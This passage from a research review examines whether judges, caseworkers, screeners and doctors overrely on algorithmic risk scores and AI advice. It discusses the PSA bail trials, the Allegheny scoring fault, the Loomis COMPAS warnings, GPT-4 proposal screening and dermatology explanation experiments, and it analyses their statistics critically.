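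Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. He told the researchers he would be astonished if it turned out to have no effect on outcomes. The trial later found no effect, so it seems unwise to judge a scoring tool by what its users say about it.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a second PSA trial, in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision from paper files. They see the charges, the police officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they choose to look up. In some cases, chosen at random, they also see the PSA. In Dane County, Hanson also heard from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, and often asked them to explain why they disagreed with the printout. The Utah judges work alone, so they don't hear lawyers' objections that might prompt them to question the score.

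### Can a trial change the behavior it measures?

Hanson said that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing its results in the cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, he treated cases with and without printouts more alike, and the trial understated the PSA's influence.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a more general problem. Let J be the probability that a judge gives way when the recommendation differs from the judge's own view. The usual analysis treats each case as separate, so showing the score in one case cannot affect the decision in another. Raji and Liu instead let J depend on what the judge has seen so far, and describe three ways this could happen:

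- A judge who sees scores more often may follow them more, because people like to use the same procedure for every case.
- A judge who sees many high-risk scores may follow them less, because there is a limit to how many people the judge is willing to treat as high risk.
- A judge who learns that earlier scores were wrong may follow later ones less.

In the simplest version of the first model, J is 1 (the judge follows the score) if the share of earlier cases with a score is above some threshold, and 0 (the judge ignores it) otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 60%. An experiment that shows scores in half of all cases would find that the judge ignores them. If the court then introduced scores in every case, the judge would follow every one. The court's forecast would be wrong even though the experiment had measured the judge's behavior correctly.

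These models are hypotheses from psychology and economics. Raji and Liu simulate them using the Dane County data, but the simulations do not show that Hanson behaved this way. Imai and colleagues checked whether a printout in one case affected later decisions and found no sign that it did. However, about half the cases had a printout throughout the study, so their check could not show what Hanson would have done with a printout every time. Researchers could test whether the share matters by giving some judges scores in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters, but this would require many judges.

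### Which recommendations do judges override?

Studies without randomization cover more judges. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) examines a risk tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges often overrode the tool, and its influence on sentences faded over time. One would expect its influence to grow if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

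A defendant's age, marital status and employment all predicted overrides toward leniency, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. An override can therefore bring in a relevant fact that the tool lacks, such as a steady job, or a bias that the tool was supposed to keep out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarizes a similar finding by Alex Albright, that judges in Kentucky's bail courts overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

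Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that the people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That may be too optimistic, since judges could have had good reasons for imprisoning them.

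*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, finds that only a minority of 62 bail judges did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. Courts assign bail cases to judges at random, so differences in results reflect the judges and not their cases. Both the stronger and the weaker judges used facts that the algorithm had not considered, but only the stronger judges picked useful ones. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the comparison as suggestive because it covers so few judges.

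Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of courts that adopted risk tools. After adoption, the odds of incarceration fell by 37% (an odds ratio of 0.63) and the odds of reoffending by 15% (0.85). If half of all defendants had gone to jail before, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce the share to 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rate the overall evidence as weak. Courts also often adopt a tool as part of a larger reform. For example, when Dane County adopted its risk tool, the PSA, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing and introduced text-message reminders, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of those changes with the effect of the PSA.

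### Following a recommendation for cover

A judge may have reasons to follow a recommendation other than thinking it right. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) uses Kentucky bail cases, only some of which came with a recommendation, to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. A recommendation of leniency made judges more lenient, beyond the effect of anything they learned from the score.

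Albright's explanation is that the recommendation helps protect judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge. If the official tool had recommended release, the judge can point to that recommendation and so suffers less for the mistake.

A related idea is that departing from a recommendation carries its own penalty, which Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In a simplified version, let q be the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will cause trouble if released, and suppose that a wrongful release and an unnecessary cash bail each carry a loss of 1. Releasing the defendant has an expected loss of q and cash bail has an expected loss of 1 − q, so without a recommendation the judge sets cash bail whenever q is above 0.5.

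Now add a penalty c for going against the recommendation:

- If the tool recommends release, the judge sets cash bail only when q > 1 − q + c, that is, when q > (1 + c)/2.
- If the tool recommends cash bail, the judge releases only when 1 − q > q + c, that is, when q < (1 − c)/2.

With c = 0.2, the two thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge follows the recommendation for any defendant whose q falls between them. Albright's idea of cover has a similar effect, but only for lenient recommendations. If a recommendation to release halves the judge's loss from a wrongful release, the judge sets cash bail only when q/2 > 1 − q, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

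In both cases the judge's estimate of the risk stays the same. A judge may follow a recommendation while believing it is wrong, which the usual definition of automation bias does not cover. A better explanation of the score might not help much here, because the judge's problem is the consequences of disagreeing, not a failure to understand the score.

Judges may also ignore scores for organizational reasons. Dasha Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing. Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local customs about reports on defendants, changes the state's sentencing commission made to the tool, and poor communication with judges.

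In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Sino Esthappan describes a third pattern, in which judges cite scores selectively to justify sanctions. In the written record, a judge who cites the score only when it supports a decision already made looks like one who follows it. Interviews are a good way to learn about such motives, but they cannot show how often each one decides a case.

### Does the evidence show that judges don't overrely?

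Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest overreliance and should ease fears of automation bias in the courts. They cite the frequent overrides, the tool's fading influence in Virginia and the null result in Dane County.

This evidence does count against blind deference. A judge who overrides a quarter or more of all recommendations is not rubber-stamping them. But the override rate doesn't show which recommendations the judge rejected. Consider two invented judges who each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

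| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 68 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 54 |

Two hypothetical judges both override a tool's recommendations 30% of the time. Judge A overrides nearly all the wrong recommendations, while Judge B follows nearly all of them and rejects many good ones. Judge B would have done better by always following the tool. Results from Angelova and colleagues suggest that real judges also differ in this way, though surely less dramatically.

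The recommendations' fading influence in Virginia is ambiguous in the same way. Judges may have learned which ones to distrust, or they may have lost interest in all of them.

The Dane County study comes closer to a real test of whether overrides are correct. Among cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether providing the printout changed how often the commissioner correctly overrode the recommendation, by giving a signature bond to someone who then caused no trouble. They found no significant change, and concluded that the commissioner did not necessarily override the PSA correctly. They also found that if the commissioner had adopted every PSA recommendation, more people would have faced unnecessary cash bail than under his own decisions.

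When the PSA recommended cash bail, the printout raised the share of defendants who got it from 43% to 52%. Some of those extra defendants may well have been people who would have behaved on a signature bond, and giving them cash bail would be overreliance. The trial was too small to estimate how many. The court studies therefore seem to rule out that judges simply defer to the scores, but they don't settle whether judges follow the wrong recommendations in particular.

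### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced better evidence on this point, though about child welfare staff and not judges. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation, or "screen in" the call. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the call a mandatory screen-in, though the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

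The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for certain facts, so staff had seen some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff saw and did. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those that staff were legally required to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

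The staff clearly used the tool to decide which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that should have carried the mandatory label.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls for which the tool displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those where it displayed the label by mistake. In the notation used earlier, b was 0.57, and a must have been above 0.66, since 66% is an average over right and wrong labels. So staff could tell right labels from wrong ones to some extent, even though every override required a supervisor's approval.

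They still followed more than half of the wrong labels. A label counts as wrong here if it differed from the tool's own correct result, even if it was right about the child. Not all of those decisions were bad, because a family whose true score was 16 or 17 might well have needed a visit.

Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. When a call should have carried the mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. They showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except in the top band.

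The results of the investigations support the staff's judgment. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 was too low, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. The social workers' decisions are an imperfect standard, but they suggest that the extra investigations went to families with greater needs.

These results don't prove that anyone noticed a faulty score. A worker who listened to the call, read the family's records and paid little attention to the score would also have agreed more closely with the correct score than with the displayed one. As in Dane County, a person and a tool can agree because they draw on the same facts. The study also had no randomized group of calls without scores, so it can't show how many of the 57% the staff would have investigated anyway.

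De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the underlying records, which still contained the correct facts, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who have only ever worked with scores might not do as well. A judge who sees a score but has no time to look up the record is also in a weaker position.

The tool displayed no explanation and none of the facts behind its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that listing the facts on the screen could have helped or hurt. Someone might have spotted the zeros and discovered the fault sooner. Or staff might have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and missed more of the high-risk calls.

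## What changes when a court's risk score comes with an explanation or a warning?

The staff in Allegheny County saw scores without explanations. Researchers have seldom tested what an explanation adds by showing one to judges. Yacoby and colleagues showed counterfactual explanations of the PSA to eight sitting state court judges, four from a Mountain state and four from the Southwest. All eight already used the PSA at work, and they had spent an average of 16.4 years on the bench.

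### Eight judges and a list of hypothetical changes

The researchers built their cases from the records of 500 defendants in an Iowa county. They picked men facing common non-violent charges and invented the names, races and birth dates. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while working through an average of 4.4 cases. For each case, the judge read the charge, the risk factors, the scores and the recommendation, which ran from A (least restrictive) to F, and chose release conditions. The judge then saw the explanation and could revise the decision. The explanation listed the single changes to the defendant's profile that would have made the recommendation less restrictive and, in a separate box, those that would have made it more restrictive.

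The judges almost always mistook these changes for facts. A judge in Daniel's case would have read "no pending charge" and concluded that the prosecutor had dropped it. One judge in the study, whose defendant had missed two hearings, read a counterfactual with one missed hearing and asked whether that was now the man's record. Another looked at the two boxes and asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" When a counterfactual added a pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was, but the counterfactual didn't specify one because the PSA adds the same points for any pending charge.

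Judges revised their decisions to fit the hypothetical facts in the counterfactual explanations until the researchers corrected them. The paper's main finding, that the explanations changed no decisions, therefore describes what judges did after being told what the explanations meant. A judge reading a court report alone would not have that help. Yacoby and colleagues warn that jailing a defendant over a conviction that exists only in a counterfactual would probably violate the right to due process.

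Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they stopped considering them. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked. Another kept the same decision and felt "more firmly convinced" that it was right, although the explanation contained nothing relevant to whether it was right.

The researchers had deliberately given the first four judges no advice on how to use the explanations. For the other four, they added a live presentation with examples. In one, a judge who thought it hardly mattered whether a defendant was 22 or 23 could use the explanation to adjust the recommendation. Nearly all of these judges could then correctly describe what a counterfactual was. But when they considered a specific defendant, they made the same mistake as the first group and then also ignored the explanations.

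One judge did describe a use for them. If a single small change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would ask somebody to explain why the PSA was so sensitive. The judge might also use the list at a hearing, for example to ask whether a person who missed court years ago had since been through treatment. Designers of explanations hope for something close to this, but the judge was talking about possible future cases.

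### Why did the judges set the explanations aside?

Yacoby and colleagues trace the reaction to legal training. Law students learn to reason counterfactually in negligence cases, where they ask whether the victim would still have been harmed if the defendant had acted reasonably. That question is about something the defendant did and could have done differently. The counterfactual in Daniel's case alters his record, which he could no longer change by the time police arrested him. It is meant to show how the tool behaves and gives a judge no information about Daniel.

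The account is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of people without legal training, who might have made the same mistakes. Yacoby and colleagues mention other possible causes, including the layout of the boxes, too little training, and the judges' habit of using the PSA without explanations. The order of events may also have mattered, because the judges saw the explanation only after announcing a decision aloud. The PSA also has only nine inputs, all visible to the judges, and a counterfactual may be more useful to a judge who does not know what went into the score.

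The judges may also have paid too little attention to the scores to care what would change them. Several said they looked mainly at the charge and the risk factors, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations when deciding cases in court. But judges in the study also described deferring to the tool. One accepted recommendations at either end of the scale and went back to the risk factors only for those in the middle. Another believed judges had instructions to follow the recommendations. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered a weaker message, that judges kept their discretion but nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

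Judges' accounts of their own reasoning cannot establish how much the scores influence them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described how three quarters of the participants decided.

The eight judges agreed closely with one another, but eight is too few for more than a rough conclusion about judges in general. If 31% of all judges would change a decision after understanding a counterfactual, a random sample of eight would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited judges through direct requests and personal referrals. The study could not measure overreliance, because nobody knew which recommendations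 in the invented cases were wrong. It does show that experienced judges can misread a common type of explanation even after coaching.

Evidence from working judges is very scarce. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review describes research on decision aids in law as "still in its infancy", and the laboratory studies it covers used mostly laypeople. The Dane County trial does not show what adding an explanation changes, because the commissioner never saw a score without the facts behind it. Most of the evidence on judges who receive a separate explanation of a score comes from eight people and about 35 invented cases.

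Experiments with laypeople are easier to run. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how defendants would behave before trial, and in one condition the risk score came with an explanation. Yacoby and colleagues, whose team includes Green, list the resulting paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), among several in which explanations did not help people evaluate algorithmic advice or use it in their decisions.

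The scores themselves had some effect. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in one of Green and Chen's experiments predicted more accurately with a score than without one, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Green and Chen also found that a score was more likely to raise participants' risk estimates when the defendant was Black. Participants tended to underestimate how much the scores had influenced them, which is another reason to be cautious about judges' self-reports.

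### What Eric Loomis could not find out

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required that COMPAS scores used at sentencing come with a warning.

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS bar chart that showed a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

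Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, because Equivant, then called Northpointe, kept the formula secret. An expert for the defense testified that the sentencing court did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. Loomis also thought that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each person with others of the same sex.

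The report listed 21 questions with Loomis's answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times before. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that he could correct any mistakes in this list and could argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. But the report did not show how many points each answer was worth, so even if he had spotted a wrong answer, he could not have shown that it mattered to the score.

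The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS because it gives them more information, but it limited the use they can make of it. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Finally, every background report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give five written cautions:

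- The developer has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
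- The tool's intended users were corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not judges passing sentence.

Loomis's sentence stood, partly because the sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. His statement is weak evidence, since his own decision was being challenged and people are poor at estimating how much advice has affected them. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that the other factors would have supported the sentence.

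The sentencing judge had already read a warning in Loomis's background report, which stated that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores when ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the warning as a sign that the judge knew the tool's limits and concluded that the scores had carried little or no weight. The facts are also consistent with the warning having had little effect.

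Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that her own court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about it, but the court refused. In Bovens's terms, the court was a forum that could question the judge who used the score but had turned away the company best placed to explain it. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, which is more demanding than receiving a printed list.

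Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the court was right to worry about COMPAS but wrong to expect judges' discretion to solve the problem. Green thinks the court should have examined the tool's quality more closely and considered more carefully whether an algorithm should affect a sentence at all.

### Do the warnings change decisions?

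A standard warning is the same for every defendant, so it can make a judge more doubtful of scores in general but gives little help in identifying the wrong ones. The caution about minority offenders comes closest to identifying them, since a judge could respond by discounting those offenders' high scores.

In the notation used earlier, suppose a warning lowers both a and b, the shares of right and wrong scores that people follow, by the same amount, d. If p is again the share of scores that are right, accuracy changes by

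−p·d + (1 − p)·d = −(2p − 1)·d.

If 80% of scores are right and the warning lowers the acceptance rates for right and wrong scores by ten percentage points each, people reject two more wrong scores and eight more right ones in every 100 cases, so accuracy falls by six percentage points. A general warning makes decisions more accurate only if most scores are wrong or if it increases the rejection rate more for wrong scores than for right ones.

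Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. The participants considered fifty past cases in which it was known whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the likelihood of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

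An estimate can change without changing the decision if it stays on the same side of a threshold. A participant who refuses bail above a 50% risk will still refuse it if the warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 60%. Only decisions in cases near the threshold would change. The algorithm's advice may also have had little influence even without a warning. In an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7% of cases.

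Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that it made essentially no difference to put the warnings in simpler language or to add that machine predictions have low accuracy. In the main version of the study, participants first decided without the machine's prediction, which might have committed them to an answer. The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions when the researchers dropped that step. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes did not change the results either.

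Feedback on past answers, together with payment for correct ones, had a small and statistically weak effect. When the researchers combined these with strong graphical warnings, participants clearly followed the advice less, but the drop was larger when the advice was closer to the truth. In the notation above, a fell by more than b, which is worse than the equal fall in the example.

These participants were former jurors making bail decisions, while the Wisconsin warnings are meant for judges passing sentence. A judge who sees COMPAS reports every week might have learned when to doubt them, or might have stopped reading the warnings. The warnings could also help by giving a defense lawyer something to quote, which the experiment did not test. But there is little evidence that they make individual readers better at catching wrong scores.

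### A display of bias

A more specific warning might work better. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that showed an AI system's supposed ethnic bias next to each of its recommendations. A red line marked the size and direction of the overall bias, and bars showed each factor's contribution.

In the study, 48 laypeople in the US, half of them Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across both races and sexes, so neither race nor sex predicted reoffending. Every participant made decisions without advice, with recommendations alone, and with recommendations plus the chart, in an order that varied between participants.

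Daish and colleagues measured bias as the absolute difference between each participant's results for two groups, such as Black and white candidates. These gaps were smallest with the chart. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions significantly fairer than they were without aid, and marginally fairer than they were with recommendations alone.

However, there was no AI system. The researchers generated the bias levels at random and paired high and low levels equally often with each type of recommendation. For every group, half the recommendations were right and half were wrong. This let the researchers control what people saw, but it also meant that the chart contained no information about which recommendations to distrust. Any improvement must therefore have come from seeing a chart about bias rather than from learning something about the system.

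It is doubtful that there was an improvement. Participants made 8 decisions without advice, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and absolute gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. Take someone who is equally accurate for both races and judges four candidates of each. Getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 percentage points without any bias. With sixteen candidates of each race, one extra right answer produces a gap of about six points. The last row below gives the average gap that chance alone would produce for a person who is right 60% of the time in both groups:

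| | No advice | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The gaps in the study are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. Daish and colleagues report that the differing numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The same problem affects their other measures of bias, such as the gap in how often participants denied parole.

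They also report that denials of parole became more accurate, with the share of denials that were of people who reoffended rising from 45% without advice to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates in each condition had reoffended, so a participant who is right more than half the time overall must also be right about more than half of their denials. The average of 45%, despite an overall accuracy of 60%, is probably due to the small numbers again, since a participant who denies parole to only one or two of eight candidates can easily be wrong every time.

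The study does give a rough measure of overreliance. Because exactly half of the recommendations were right, the published averages are enough to calculate both rates:

a = agreement + accuracy − 0.5
b = agreement − accuracy + 0.5

Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, so a fell from 0.68 to 0.66 and b from 0.49 to 0.47. Neither agreement nor accuracy changed significantly, so there is no sign that the chart helped participants catch wrong recommendations. To find out whether a bias display can do that, researchers would need a system with a real bias, a chart that reports it correctly, and the same number of decisions in every condition.

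## Do explanations help other decision-makers catch wrong recommendations?

Most experiments on explanations and wrong recommendations have tested people other than judges. In an influential early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with tasks such as law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) lists the study among five in which people who received wrong advice decided worse, on average, than they would have without AI.

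Newer experiments ask whether a rationale written by a language model makes errors easier to spot or just makes the advice more persuasive.

### Screening proposals with GPT-4

MIT Solve, a program that funds start-ups with a social purpose, receives far more applications than its staff can read closely. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment on the program's first round of screening. In it, 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 health proposals. Of these people, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 undergraduates on a business course, so the trade press is wrong to call all 228 "experienced evaluators".

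Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order. The conditions were no AI advice, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal on each of five criteria, and the same recommendations with a written rationale. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal.

The screeners regarded three of the criteria as factual: whether the project had a prototype, addressed the challenge question, and used technology. They regarded the other two as matters of judgment: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often their decisions agreed with GPT-4's:

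| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The bare recommendation had a large effect in every row. Adding the rationale clearly increased agreement only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of judgment.

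Published accounts of the experiment quote several figures that are easy to mix up:

- **19 percentage points** is the increase in agreement when screeners had AI advice, compared with no AI. It does not measure the effect of the rationale. The abstract of the later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), says "19%", but the working-paper abstract that Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care reproduces says percentage points. Only the second fits the table, since a rise from 54% to 73% is a relative increase of 35%.
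- **9 percentage points** is the increase in rejections with AI advice of either kind, again compared with no AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* reports this one correctly. The increase was 6.5 points with the bare recommendation and 11.5 with the rationale.
- **12 percentage points** is the only one of these figures that compares the rationale with the bare recommendation, and it applies only to rejections on matters of judgment.
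- **67%** is the average agreement across all three conditions, including decisions by people who saw no advice. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* mistakenly presents it as how often evaluators accepted the recommendations.

These figures don't show whether the screeners followed wrong advice, because the proposals have no known correct answers. The researchers used outside experts' judgments as the standard, and their conclusions changed between versions. In 2024 they reported that screeners with bare recommendations chose better proposals than either of the other groups. In 2025 they reported that both kinds of AI advice led to better choices than no AI, with no difference in quality between the two. In the 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, they again report that bare recommendations improved decisions and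 that recommendations with rationales did not.

The versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but in all of them it was no better than the recommendation alone. According to Okoone's account of the 2026 version, the rationale led screeners to pass fewer proposals that the four experts would have rejected, but also to reject substantially more that the experts wanted to keep. In the notation used earlier, it raised both a and b for rejections, as the complacency hypothesis predicts.

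Part of the harm came from how the researchers set up GPT-4. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals, so the researchers made GPT-4 reject any proposal it rated below 75% on any criterion. They call this cutoff somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 rejected 58% of the proposals, while screeners without AI rejected 32%. A more lenient cutoff would have given the screeners fewer wrong rejections to follow.

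GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before it produced the percentages, so these rationales were not strictly post-hoc. Lane and colleagues stress that the rationales were still plausible text, not a record of how the model reached its decision.

### Is this mole cancerous?

Medical images have known diagnoses, which makes wrong advice easier to identify. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

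The members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. An image-recognition model advised them, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right for ten and wrong for two. Everyone saw the model's prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. The GPT-4V explanations were fully post-hoc, since a separate system wrote them after the prediction.

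Participants also judged every photograph without the model's help. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with it:

| Shown with the prediction | All images | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

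The formats that helped most when the advice was right also reduced accuracy the most when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, a fall in accuracy on the wrong-advice images means an equal rise in b.

The written explanation still came out ahead overall because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the advice was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the share of advice that is right, the net benefit is

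4.8p − 6.5(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above about 0.58. The same explanations would therefore have lowered accuracy if the model had been right only half the time, assuming people trusted it just as much. They might not have, if they had noticed how often it was wrong.

The estimates for wrong advice are fairly rough because each format's figure is based on about 310 answers. Written explanations did more harm than the bare prediction, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035). The formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Participants averaged 75.8% with AI help and 69.7% without it, but they would have reached 83.3% by always copying the model.

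When the model was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people with these explanations were more confident in their wrong answers. This matters outside the laboratory because misplaced confidence could keep someone from seeing a doctor about a mole.

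### Are doctors immune?

The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image, with the software suggesting names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI help raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. The researchers conclude that doctors resist the AI's errors, and the MIT article's subheading says that clinicians "caught AI errors".

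However, accuracy is a poor test of how well people resist wrong advice. A group that is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, while the members of the public had almost 70 to lose. A doctor can also follow wrong advice without becoming less accurate. If a photograph shows the rash of Lyme disease, a doctor who switches from eczema to ringworm because the AI suggests it has adopted the AI's mistake, but would have been wrong anyway. Counting how often doctors entered the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a more direct test.

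The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues found that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. People with more expertise in skin disease were also less likely to be "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only on images where the AI was also correct.

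That definition can count physicians as deferential even if they ignored the AI. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice. One who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would get all of them wrong about 74% of the time (0.885^2.5). Less skilled participants are more likely to count as deferential, whatever they think of the AI. This may explain part of the finding that deferential participants had done worse without help, which the researchers take as a sign that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

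Physicians gained least from the written explanations, which raised their accuracy by 17.7 points. The prediction alone did 8.1 points better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points better to 4.4 points worse, so it is too early to say that physicians do best without an explanation.

The written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, and some of this improvement remained when the AI was wrong. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged can still be useful if it helps doctors recognize which cases to refer to a specialist.

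### Does it help to decide first?

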